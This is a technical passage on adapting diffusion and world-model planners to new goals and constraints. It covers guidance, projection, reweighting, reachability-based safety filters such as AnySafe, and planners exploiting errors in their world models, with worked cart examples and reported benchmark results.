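The simplest new goal to give Diffuser is a destination. A user overwrites the last state in the table as well as the first, and the network fills in the states and actions between them. Janner and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes, where a reference expert scores 100. Diffuser averaged 119.5 with a fixed goal and, without retraining, 129.4 when the goal changed every episode. IQL, which trains a policy, fell from 47.0 to 16.9. MPPI scored 21.5 with changing goals, even though it planned with the true dynamics,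 because it received no reward until it reached the distant goal.

For other objectives, Diffuser uses *guidance*. At each round of denoising, it shifts the table a little in the direction that lowers a cost *C*:

$$\mu \;\leftarrow\; \mu - \alpha\,\sigma^2\,\nabla C(\mu),$$

where α sets the strength of the shift. A user can combine several objectives by adding their gradients. With one trained model and different guidance, Diffuser scored 45.6 out of 100 at stacking blocks in a given order and 58.9 at rearranging them, while two methods that train policies scored zero on both. In some other tests the cost was itself a network trained on labelled rewards, so a new objective of that kind would need training even though the planner's weights stay fixed.

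Guidance moves a plan toward satisfying a constraint but does not guarantee that the plan will satisfy it. Suppose the cart's position must stay at or below 1, the cost is the squared distance above 1, and the network outputs a position of 1.2. The gradient is 0.4. With α = 1 and σ² = 0.5, guidance moves the position to exactly 1. In a late round, with σ² = 0.01, it moves the position only to 1.196. If the trajectories in the training data often went past 1, the network can also move the plan back over the limit between guidance shifts. A larger α makes each shift larger, but it can also produce trajectories unlike any in the data.

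### Goals that a gradient misses

Like other gradient-based methods, guidance can also get stuck at a local optimum and miss a better plan. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) adds a search to address this. The planner first generates varied trajectories by pushing them apart in the parts of the state that the objective does not depend on, such as a robot arm's joint angles when the objective concerns only blocks. It then picks a random point on each trajectory, keeps everything before that point, adds some noise to the trajectory and denoises it again with guidance towards the new goal. Finally, it chooses the best-scoring result.

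In one test, an agent had to pass a piece of gold lying off the shortest route through a maze. The tree-guided planner averaged 43.7, compared with 21.1 for guiding many samples and keeping the best, and 6.8 for Diffuser with guidance. In another test, a robot arm had to choose between a broad region with a moderate reward and a narrow one with a higher reward. The tree-guided planner scored 66.8 and the best-of-many method scored 35.7. The tree-guided planner still scored 66.6 without the step that pushes trajectories apart, so regenerating parts of existing plans accounted for almost all the gain. On ordinary pick-and-place tasks, the advantage was much smaller, at 49.1 to 45.6. The search also takes extra computation.

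This may be enough for a user who needs only one good route to an awkward goal. But when the plan must avoid a forbidden region, a high average score is little use if the best-scoring plan still crosses the region's edge.

### Projection onto the allowed set

*Projection* replaces a generated trajectory with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2024) introduces DPCC, a method that does this after every round of denoising. An optimiser looks for the smallest change to the trajectory's values that makes it obey both the new constraints and a model of the machine's dynamics.

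A plan changed to meet a new constraint must still obey the dynamics. Suppose the planner generates the moves +1, +1, 0 and the positions 1, 2, 2 for the cart, and a new rule forbids positions above 1. Changing only the positions gives 1, 1, 1, but the moves are still +1, +1, 0, so the real cart drives to 2. If the cart can move only in whole steps, the nearest plan that obeys both the rule and the dynamics has the moves +1, 0, 0.

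Römer and colleagues tested DPCC on a simulated robot arm whose tip had to reach a line without hitting six pillars. The training data contained 96 demonstrations, four for each of 24 routes, and the test added forbidden regions. This table gives the share of runs that reached the line without entering a forbidden region.

| Method | No safety margin | With safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraints | 7% | not applicable |
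| Guidance | 9% | 13% |
| Projection without dynamics | 7% | 7% |
| One projection, after denoising | 32% | 96% |
| DPCC, least-changed plan | 49% | 98% |

The margin is a form of constraint tightening. The arm replans at every step, so the margin has to cover only the error of a single step. However, an allowed plan must exist at each step, and DPCC cannot ensure this. With the margin, projecting once at the end was almost as safe as projecting in every round, but the arm took an average of 79 steps instead of 69.

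Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) argue in *DiRecT* that projecting in every round can do harm, because the constraints apply to the finished plan and a half-noisy table doesn't need to satisfy them. In each round, DiRecT estimates the finished plan from the noisy table, finds a nearby plan that satisfies the constraints, and shifts the table by a scaled version of the difference between those two plans. The last round returns a plan that satisfies the constraints exactly, if the optimiser finds one, though the machine's real path can still differ from the plan.

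| Test | Guidance | Projection in every round | DiRecT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, large new obstacles | 4% | 22% | 97% |
| Maze, narrow passages | 0% | 78% | 94% |
| Robot arm among pillars | 88% | 77% | 100% |

These figures are the shares of runs without a violation. In the narrow maze, projection scored only about a tenth as high as DiRecT on completing the task, so most of its safe runs accomplished little. DiRecT took 98 seconds to plan a route through that maze but 0.7 seconds for the arm. Guidance did far better on the arm here than in Römer and colleagues' test, so its performance evidently depends on the implementation, and results from one implementation are weak evidence about another.

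### Reweighting the plans

*Reweighting* makes forbidden trajectories less likely and leaves the others alone. In Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, the method, TCA-DPC, starts from the probability *P*(τ) that the trained planner gives each trajectory. The function Φ(τ) measures how badly the trajectory violates the new constraints and is zero if it obeys them all. The new probability is

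$$Q_\beta(\tau) = \frac{P(\tau)\,e^{-\beta\Phi(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where *Z* is the sum of *P*(τ)e^(−βΦ(τ)) over all trajectories, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Every allowed trajectory has Φ = 0, so its probability is multiplied by *e*⁰ = 1 and divided by *Z*. Since *Z* is the same for all of them, an allowed trajectory that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Let *p* be the total original probability of the allowed trajectories, and assume it is greater than zero. *Z* is at least *p*, so a forbidden trajectory's new probability is at most *P*(τ)e^(−βΦ(τ))/*p*, which shrinks to zero as β grows.

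Suppose the planner knows three trajectories, and a new obstacle blocks the most common one.

| Trajectory | Violation Φ | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70% | 24.0% | 4.1% | 0.01% |
| B | 0 | 20% | 50.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| C | 0 | 10% | 25.3% | 32.0% | 33.3% |

B is always twice as likely as C. In the previous section, a penalty stopped working when someone multiplied the goal cost by ten. That can't happen here because the formula has no goal cost and weighs the violation only against the trajectory's original probability.

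A real planner can't list all its possible trajectories, and if it drew more samples, most might come from the blocked route. TCA-DPC instead searches over all the random numbers used in denoising, which together determine the plan. It changes them in small, partly random steps that tend to reduce the violation, and accepts or rejects each step by a rule that would produce samples from *Q* if it ran long enough. In the experiments it had four candidate plans and normally took five steps per candidate, so the proof about relative probabilities holds only approximately for the plans it generates.

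The right β depends on the units of Φ. The experiments measured violations in metres, so a plan that went 1 cm into a forbidden region at one step had a violation of about 0.01. With β = 10, this reduces its weight by only 10%. With β = 1,000, it reduces the weight to about 0.005% of its original value. TCA-DPC therefore adjusts β after each decision according to *f*, the share of candidates that fail a check of the constraints:

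$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta + \kappa\,(f - \delta),$$

with β kept between 0 and a maximum of 10,000. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set the target δ to 25% and the gain κ to 500. If all four candidates fail, β rises by 375. If one fails it stays the same, and if none fails it drops by 125.

The robot executes the first action of a candidate that passed the check, preferring the one closest to its previous plan. If none passes, TCA-DPC runs up to ten more rounds of steps. If there is still no passing candidate, it continues the previous plan for at most three decisions in a row. After that, it executes the first action of the candidate whose worst violation is smallest. This last fallback has no guarantee, and the robot may start on a plan that the check has already found to break a constraint.

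### How reweighting compared with projection

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same 96 demonstrations as the DPCC experiment and ran each method 50 times on each of three layouts of new forbidden regions. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation when no safety margin was used.

| Method | Top left | Top right | Both sides | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
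| Unmodified planner | 10% | 6% | 2% | 6.0% |
| Checking alone | 90% | 46% | 48% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting, β fixed at 10 | 94% | 38% | 62% | 64.7% |
| TCA-DPC | 94% | 80% | 74% | 82.7% |
| DPCC, least-changed plan | 90% | 78% | 46% | 71.3% |
| DPCC, plan closest to the last one | 68% | 68% | 56% | 64.0% |

Most of TCA-DPC's lead over the better projection method came from the layout with regions on both sides. In the other two layouts, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

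With a safety margin of 2.5 cm, TCA-DPC lost its lead over DPCC. TCA-DPC succeeded in 100%, 98% and 90% of runs, while the better version of DPCC had no violations in any layout and succeeded in every run in the two-sided one. DPCC gains most from a margin because projection puts many of its plans right at the edge of the allowed region. Engineers who can estimate the dynamics error therefore have little reason to prefer TCA-DPC on this task. Its advantage is that it needs only a violation score and the score's gradient, whereas DPCC needs an explicit description of the allowed region.

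The automatic adjustment of β also matters less than the table suggests. With the margin, 84% of runs in the two-sided layout succeeded with β fixed at 1,000 and 90% with the adjusted β, a difference well within the uncertainty. The main benefit of the adjustment is that nobody has to find a suitable value for each new constraint. TCA-DPC took about 1.0 second per decision and DPCC about 0.7, so both would be too slow for a fast-moving machine without more optimisation.

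### Behaviour missing from the demonstrations

Reweighting can't create a trajectory that the planner would never generate. Suppose the example includes a fourth trajectory, D, a long detour that obeys every rule but that no demonstrator ever took. If D's original probability is zero, it stays at zero for every β. Now suppose the obstacle also blocks B and C, with violations of 1 and 3. As β grows, almost all the probability moves to B, which has the least serious violation, even though D is safe.

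A diffusion planner can produce routes that appear in no single demonstration by joining pieces of different ones. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it generated V-shaped ones by switching between two paths where they crossed. In Römer and colleagues' arm experiments, at most 2.1% of the demonstrations satisfied the new constraints with the margin included, and in one layout none did, yet both DPCC and TCA-DPC succeeded in most runs. Each plan covered only eight time steps, so the planner needed suitable short segments, not a complete demonstration of the new route. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) notes that planners which model entire trajectories generalise less well to unfamiliar pairs of start and goal.

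A planner can find a route with a small probability, but it may need too many samples. Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz (2026) calculate in *P3* that a route with a probability of 1% needs 69 independent samples for an even chance of appearing at least once, and a route with a probability of one in a million needs about 693,000. Their planner keeps a population of plans from one decision to the next, adding a little noise to each and denoising it again, so that a rare route survives once the planner has found it. In a narrow corridor with four forbidden regions, the planner succeeded in 35% of runs with 16 fresh plans per decision and in 99% with 16 retained plans. With a single retained plan it succeeded in only 6%, because it had no other plans to select from.

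Choosing better among a planner's candidate plans may not be enough when the surroundings have changed. *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied a diffusion planner for cars with four sets of adjustable weights, each trained for a different area. In three new areas, its planned paths strayed sideways by 13.7 m on average at their furthest point. Choosing the best of the four plans with perfect hindsight would have reduced this by only 0.9 m. Further training on 20 scenes from one of the new areas, mixed with old scenes, reduced the deviation from 12.4 m to 6.9 m on separate test scenes. These results come from only four candidates and measure planned paths rather than driving. On another dataset, similar training improved the planned paths but made simulated driving worse. Still, a user who needs behaviour that none of the available plans contains will probably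 have to collect data and retrain.

The restriction to familiar behaviour also protects the machine from strange plans, including those that result from model exploitation. *MOSAIC* (Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mazes where the planner's only information about the walls came from its training data and the new cost covered only the added obstacles. Without any steering, 38.8% of trajectories hit a wall. Guidance raised this to 50.3%, because it pushed trajectories away from the new obstacles without accounting for the walls. The MOSAIC method, which reweights plans without using gradients, reduced the rate to 23.2%, and to 3.9% with an extra penalty for trajectories unlike the training data. The penalty made no clear difference when a robot arm had to avoid new obstacles, presumably because the cost already covered what mattered in that task.

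A planner with a world model drives the cart into the unrecorded wall on its left. A reweighted diffusion planner trained on the same log would almost never generate a leftward move, because the log contains none. The cart would stay clear of the wall, but it would still not reach a goal at −1 if someone removed the wall.

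## Using a safety filter that accepts new constraints

Checking constraints over the planning horizon does not cover what happens beyond it. A *safety filter* is a separate component that tests whether the machine could still stay safe after each proposed action, and replaces the action if it could not.

Suppose the cart has momentum. Each action now changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the cart then moves by its new speed. The goal is at 30, positions above 15 are forbidden, and the planner looks two steps ahead. Starting from rest at 0, the cart accelerates at every step until it is at position 6 with speed 3. The lowest-cost plan is to accelerate twice more, reaching positions 10 and then 15, which are both allowed, so the planner executes the first of those actions.

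| Position | Speed | Does an acceptable two-step plan exist? | Where the cart stops if it brakes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | Yes | 9 |
| 10 | 4 | Yes | 16 |
| 13 | 3 | No | 16 |
| 15 | 2 | No | 16 |

At position 10 the cart can no longer avoid the violation, but the planner still finds an acceptable plan because its horizon ends after braking takes the cart to 13 and then 15. Control theorists say that such a planner lacks recursive feasibility. A four-step horizon would have revealed the problem, but a faster cart would need a longer one.

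### The safe set and its value function

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is named after the differential equation it solves in continuous time. It starts from a *failure set*, the states a person wants to rule out. The *unsafe set* contains those states and every state from which failure is inevitable. All other states form the *safe set*. The cart at position 10 with speed 4 has not failed, but it is in the unsafe set.

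To compute these sets, engineers first choose a margin function ℓ(*x*) that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the cart, ℓ is 15 minus the position. The *safety value function* is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it does its best to keep that margin large:

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(x_t).$$

The state is safe if *V*(*x*) is at least zero. The function also satisfies a recursive equation:

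$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(x,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the best state reachable in one step. At position 10 with speed 4, the margin is 5, and the three possible next states have values of −1, −5 and −10. The value is therefore −1, so the cart will overshoot by at least 1. Later gains can't make up for an earlier failure, as they can in an ordinary value function that adds up rewards, because the minimum margin along a path never rises again.

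The filter uses *V* to test the state that a proposed action would lead to:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if } V\big(f(x,a_{\text{proposed}})\big) \ge 0,\\ \arg\max_a V\big(f(x,a)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the cart is at 6, the planner proposes accelerating, which would lead to a state with a value of −1, so the filter brakes instead. After this single replacement, all the planner's proposals pass, and the cart comes to rest at exactly 15.

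Engineers can solve the recursive equation on a grid of states, but this becomes impractical beyond about six state variables (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*). For larger systems, they use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that approximates *V*, without a guarantee that the result is correct.

Another kind of filter uses a *control barrier function* to limit how quickly the machine may approach the edge of a known safe set, so it adjusts actions smoothly instead of switching abruptly. A *predictive safety filter* simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepts the action if the simulation ends in a known safe state. JEPA-Shield's test of whether a vehicle can still stop works in a similar way. A predictive filter is easy to adapt to a new constraint because it checks the constraint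 on a freshly simulated path. However, it needs a fallback that ends in a safe state, and standing still is not always safe.

### Failures that are easy to see but hard to define

A margin function for spilling a bag of sweets is hard to write, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learned one in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They trained a classifier to detect failures from a world model's latent state, then learned the value function *V* and a safety policy from trajectories that the world model imagined. In one simulated sequence, a robot arm pushed two blocks too hard. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but *V* was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, a block fell in 36% of trials without the filter and 20% with it, and the arm completed its task more often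 with the filter.

On a physical arm lifting an open bag of Skittles, the filter reduced a poorly trained policy's spills by 63.6%, though at least one sweet still spilled in about a quarter of the runs. How well the filter works depends on the world model's training data. In a driving test with no right turns in the training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Classifying an unsafe state as safe is more dangerous, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome in situations its training data doesn't cover.

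As with the pan of wax, the latent state can lack the information the filter needs. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) added safety filters to a CEM planner that steered a simulated ball through a maze towards a goal image. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block in the maze, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter using the planner's latent state could not distinguish the two scenes in any pair, although the block was visible in the images. A filter with its own encoder, trained on safety labels, correctly classified the action in both scenes in 86% of pairs.

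With both filters calibrated to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, the planner reached 39% of reachable goals using the first filter and 72% using the second, the same rate as without a filter. The second filter cut the share of episodes ending in a collision with the block from 11% to 1%, and with a wall from 37% to 6%. These results come from one maze and one world model.

### Why a new constraint makes the value function out of date

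A planner can test a new constraint on its next set of candidate plans. A filter based on a value function cannot, because *V* summarises what can happen after each state for one specific failure set. Changing that set can change the values of states far from it, much as changing the cost makes a terminal value wrong.

Making a limit stricter or looser by the same amount in every state requires no retraining. If someone moves the cart's limit from 15 to 12, the margin falls by 3 in every state. The value function is a minimum or maximum of these margins, so it also falls by 3, and the new value function is *V* − 3.

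Adding a different forbidden region is harder, even if a value function for that region already exists. For example, a car may be too close to two obstacles to stop, with one blocking the left and middle lanes and the other blocking the middle and right lanes. The car could steer around either obstacle alone, so separate filters for the two obstacles would each classify the car as safe, but it will crash because together they block every lane. The engineer therefore needs a value function for the combined failure set.

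### Families of safe sets and updates during operation

If engineers know roughly what will change, they can do the computation in advance. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats each quantity that might change as an extra state variable that stays constant over time. A network learns *V* for all values of these quantities at once, so an update only requires giving the network the new values.

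In one simulation, a vehicle fleeing a pursuer suddenly lost half its turning ability. It narrowly escaped with the updated value function, but a filter that still assumed normal steering reacted too late and the vehicles collided. Training took 75 minutes, hardly longer than for one fixed turning limit. The researchers also used the method for a rocket whose landing pad drifts, and for three vehicles whose required separations vary. The method has no formal guarantee, and it can't handle a change unless someone described it with a parameter beforehand.

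In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), Santos, Li and colleagues recompute the safe set while the robot is moving. A person says, for example, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, which connects images with text, finds the area in the camera image, and the system adds it to a map of forbidden areas. The system then computes the new *V* starting from the old one, which saves time because most values barely change.

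In two simulated homes and one test with a real robot, the robot using this filter avoided both the obstacles and the forbidden area, while an MPPI planner that received the same area as a large penalty either hit an obstacle or drove through the area. In one of the homes, an update took about three seconds, and an instruction that came 12 seconds into the run was too late to keep the robot out. The wording of the instruction also affected the size of the marked area, which was 0.83 times the true size for "floor mat and weights" but about four times too large for "exercise station". The robot's state had only three variables, two for position and one for heading, so a grid was still practical.

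### AnySafe

In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) train one latent filter that accepts an image of an outcome to avoid. For example, if an operator supplies an image of sweets in one corner of a table, the filter should stop a robot from sweeping them there. The operator can later change the constraint by supplying an image of the sweets in a different corner.

The filter needs a measure of how close the current situation is to the picture. The world model's raw latent state works poorly for this, so the researchers train a small network *P*, the *failure projector*, to turn latent states into vectors that are similar when the situations are similar in the relevant way. For a latent state *z* and the encoded constraint picture *z*_c, the margin is

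$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos\big(P(z), P(z_c)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A state belongs to the failure set if ℓ is at or below a threshold δ. With δ = −0.7, for example, any state with a cosine of 0.7 or more counts as a failure.

Training the filter takes the following steps.

1. Train *P* on pairs of images whose true similarity is known. In the car experiment, the similarity was 1 for identical positions and decreased with the squared distance between them.
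2. Draw a random image from the world model's training data and treat it as the forbidden outcome.
3. Let the world model imagine trajectories, and update a value function *V*(*z*; *z*_c) and a safety policy that both take the constraint picture as an input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new images, so that the filter learns to avoid many different outcomes.

Steps 2 and 3 don't require anyone to label these images as failures. A goal-conditioned policy learns in much the same way, except that the recorded states serve as goals to reach instead of outcomes to avoid. The value function receives the full latent states and uses the projected ones only for the margin. When Agrawal and colleagues gave it only projected states, the resulting safety policy kept the car safe for only 50.4% of starting points, because the projection had discarded the car's heading.

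Conformal calibration sets the threshold δ using held-out pairs of images that a person regards as showing the same failure. A new pair of this kind then falls within the failure set with at least a chosen probability. Changing δ shifts every margin equally, so an operator can enlarge or shrink the forbidden region without retraining. At run time, the filter accepts an action if the predicted next state has a value above δ.

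### How AnySafe performed

The simulated car drove at a constant 1 m/s and could only steer. The failure region was a circle of radius 0.5 m. Filters with a fixed constraint always had to avoid the centre of the map, while the researchers tested the adaptable filters with 50 different constraints. They also ran each safety policy from 250 starting points where a perfect controller could have avoided failure.

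| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe | Starting points kept safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed constraint, true positions | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| Adaptable constraint, true positions | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Fixed constraint, camera images | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe, camera images | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the failure projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |

AnySafe's safety policy was about as good as that of the filter trained for one constraint. AnySafe was somewhat less accurate at telling safe states from unsafe ones, and the share of unsafe states it classified as safe was twice as large. That loss of accuracy is modest for a filter that can accept new constraints, but classifying unsafe states as safe is the more dangerous kind of error.

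Recalibrating the same filter for circles of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m changed the car's average closest approach to 0.377, 0.477 and 0.569 m. The operator could therefore control the size of the region fairly precisely, but between 8% and 12% of runs still ended in failure.

In the physical experiment, a Franka arm, a common research robot, swept small objects across a table with a brush. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded trajectories, 1,000 of which were random movements. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 sweeps towards different forbidden regions, then replayed the commands with the filter switched on. With AnySafe, the objects were inside the forbidden distance less than 2% of the time. The alternative used three filters, each trained for one region, and chose the closest match for each picture. It often failed to protect the region shown in the picture.

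In a further test, AnySafe and the fixed filters produced similar safety values for the three regions that the fixed filters covered. When the researchers then supplied a picture of a region between two of these, only AnySafe detected the danger as the objects approached.

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the calibration. Calibrating the threshold on the similarity measure limits how often the system fails to recognise a forbidden outcome that has already happened. But the filter applies that threshold to the learned value function, which predicts whether the outcome will become unavoidable. The researchers prove that this is valid for a perfect value function and assume that the learned one's errors are small. A calibration level of 99.5% in the car experiment therefore did not mean that 99.5% of runs were safe.

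The filter can't accept literally "any" constraint. The picture must resemble images in the world model's training data, and *P* must have learned the relevant kind of similarity. Both experiments used similarity of position, which required labels for where the car or the objects were. A projector trained on positions would be of little use for a picture of spilled liquid. The filter also takes only one picture at a time, and checking two pictures separately can miss traps like the one facing the car between two obstacles.

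### Constraints in a sentence

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained filters that receive camera images and an instruction that can name several things to avoid, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". They compared these filters with sets of filters trained for one object each.

In a simulated task of moving a block, the robot hit a forbidden object in 76% of runs without a filter, 56% with the single-object filters and 46% with the general one. In a wiping task, the general filter did worse, allowing collisions in 72% of runs compared with 58%. In a separate test of the block-moving task, replacing the objects with ones not seen in training raised the collision rate from 26% to 52%. Even for familiar objects, these rates are far too high for the filter to be a robot's only protection.

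Training such a filter also requires a way to identify failures. Here the simulator identified them, because vision-language models were unreliable. The best of the eleven that Tabbara and colleagues tested recognised only 56.4% of failures.

### Changing the task while keeping the failure set

Often only the task changes, not the constraint, and then the filter can stay as it is. The cart's value function *V* depends only on its dynamics and the limit at 15, so moving the goal from 30 to 100, or multiplying the goal cost by ten, doesn't change *V*. If the limit were written as a penalty instead, the same change could outweigh the penalty and lead the cart to cross the limit. With a filter, an operator who enters a wrong or malicious goal can make the cart useless but can't make it cross the limit, provided that the filter works and the operator can't edit it.

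Oh and colleagues prove that this separation need not reduce performance. They consider a *perfect filter*, which lets every safe action through and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. A controller acting through such a filter can do everything a safe controller could do and nothing else, so the best behaviour available through the filter is also the best safe behaviour. Engineers can therefore compute one filter and reuse it for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. In two simulated tasks, policies trained with a predictive filter had no violations in five training runs each, and earned at least as much reward as policies trained without one. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's Skittles filter likewise protected a human operator and two different policies without modification.

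The proof assumes that the controller learns with the filter in place. A planner whose world model does not include the filter may keep proposing an action that the filter keeps replacing. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, even a reference filter given the block's exact position left the ball stuck in 22% of episodes with a reachable goal. Wall collisions fell from 37% to 3% of all episodes, but the success rate when the goal was reachable rose only from 72% to 74%. The filter mostly replaced collisions with standstills, which is an improvement in a maze but not for an aircraft that must keep moving to stay in the air.

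A new task can also create dangers that the old failure set omits. For example, a filter that prevents collisions won't stop a robot from spilling soup when its cargo changes from boxes to bowls. A new goal can also take the machine to states where the learned *V* is inaccurate. It is therefore sensible to keep a fixed failure set for harms that matter in every task, and to let operators add constraints but not remove any. Filters such as AnySafe could then handle the added constraints.

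The same separation applies to software agents. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a safety filter for other language models. In a simulated driving task, one filter improved the success of several models without retraining. A comparison filter that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash intervened too late for recovery. In a shopping task, the filter kept the basket within a $50 budget from seven of eight starting points, no better than GPT-4o did without special training. Pandya and colleagues computed each filter for one fixed definition of failure and list accepting new definitions at run time as future work.

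## Testing whether the new plan relies on errors in the model

Constraints and safety filters can keep a machine safe while it pursues a new objective, but they can't show that its plan will achieve it. Some plans reach the goal only in the world model's predictions. Planners are good at finding such plans because they compare thousands of candidates and keep those with the lowest predicted cost.

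### Model exploitation as selection

A low predicted cost can mean that a plan is good, or only that the model underestimates its cost. Suppose a planner compares six plans, and the model's errors average zero.

| Plan | Real cost | Model's error | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3.0 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| C | 4.0 | +0.9 | 4.9 |
| D | 5.0 | −3.2 | 1.8 |
| E | 6.0 | +1.1 | 7.1 |
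| F | 7.0 | +1.1 | 8.1 |

The planner picks D, which actually costs 5.0, although A would have cost 2.0. The model is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which favors plans whose costs the model underestimates. This is model exploitation, and it can happen even when the cost function is correct.

Searching more plans makes the problem worse. If the plans all have the same real cost and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the model underestimates the chosen plan's cost by about 1.5σ on average when the planner picks from 10 plans, 2.5σ from 100 and 3.2σ from 1,000. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates this error as σ√(2 log *N*) for large numbers of plans *N*. Real planners adapt their samples, and similar plans have similar errors, so the formula shows how the error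 tends to grow but doesn't predict its exact size.

The gap depends more on the size of the errors than on the number of plans. Going from 100 plans to 1,000 adds 0.7σ to it, whereas doubling σ doubles it. A new objective that draws the search away from the training data usually increases σ. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal in a block-pushing task, bad plans that the model overrated came to account for half of the planner's failures.

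Average prediction error is a poor measure of this risk, partly because an error that adds the same amount to every plan's cost doesn't change which plan is chosen. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave two models further training that lowered each one's prediction error by 23%. They then used each model to choose among 128 plans per situation, all of which they had executed in a simulator. The training closed half the gap between choosing with the model and choosing by the actual outcomes for a model used to push a block, but made no difference for one used to move a cube.

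Accurate reward predictions on the old objective can also mislead, because the model may still be poor at predicting how actions change the quantities a new objective depends on. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on a running task. The largest predicted rewards almost as well as any other, but it was the worst at predicting how actions change quantities such as speed, and its planning performance collapsed.

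### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Optimising an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat can produce a mosaic of coloured blocks, known as an *adversarial example*. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ask in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* whether planners exploit errors in world models in the same way. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to when executed.

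Their main test used DINO-WM on Wall, where a point must pass through a door into another room. CEM drew 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations and refitted its distribution to the best 30. After every iteration, the researchers executed the current plan from the starting position, without replanning. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30. In a longer run, it was 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the success rate dropped.

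On 52% of the problems where the planner had found a working plan, it replaced that plan with a final one that failed. In each of the 61 problems where the researchers could compare the two, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven included both CEM and MPPI and all three world models tested.

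These results correct an earlier impression, based on one task, that sampling planners resist model errors. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found a large gap between predicted and real cost for a gradient-based planner, but almost none for CEM. They measured this gap in a point maze, where Tian and colleagues also found that CEM with DINO-WM lost no problems.

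An obvious safeguard is to detect bad plans before executing them. Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores could separate plans that still worked from plans that no longer did, on problems that CEM had already solved. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is chance. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on a cube-moving task. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than chance. The best of the other prediction-based scores and the best action-based score both reached 0.63.

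The planner has already selected these plans because their predictions were convincing. On Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be in all but one of the failing plans.

### An error in the training data

Part of the trouble on Wall came from a mistake in the released dataset. For each unit of action, the point moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned from both and predicted half the actual change in position for each action. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out validation data looked normal.

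When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. In a smaller test, the same fine-tuning on the faulty positions reached only 42% success. So the most dramatic result reflects data quality as much as planning. But the faulty positions can't explain three of the seven affected combinations, which involved other tasks.

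### The round-trip check

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted result. Tian and colleagues use them to test whether the planned actions are consistent with the predicted states. They train a small network *g* on real transitions to estimate the action between two consecutive latent states. During planning, they apply *g* to the predicted states and compare its estimate with the planned action.

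Suppose the model predicts that commands move the cart only half as far as they really do. It predicts that a command of 2 takes the cart from 0 to 2, but the real cart would end at 4. In the real transitions, a movement of 2 always followed a command of 1. The network therefore outputs a command of 1 for the predicted movement, which doesn't match the planned 2.

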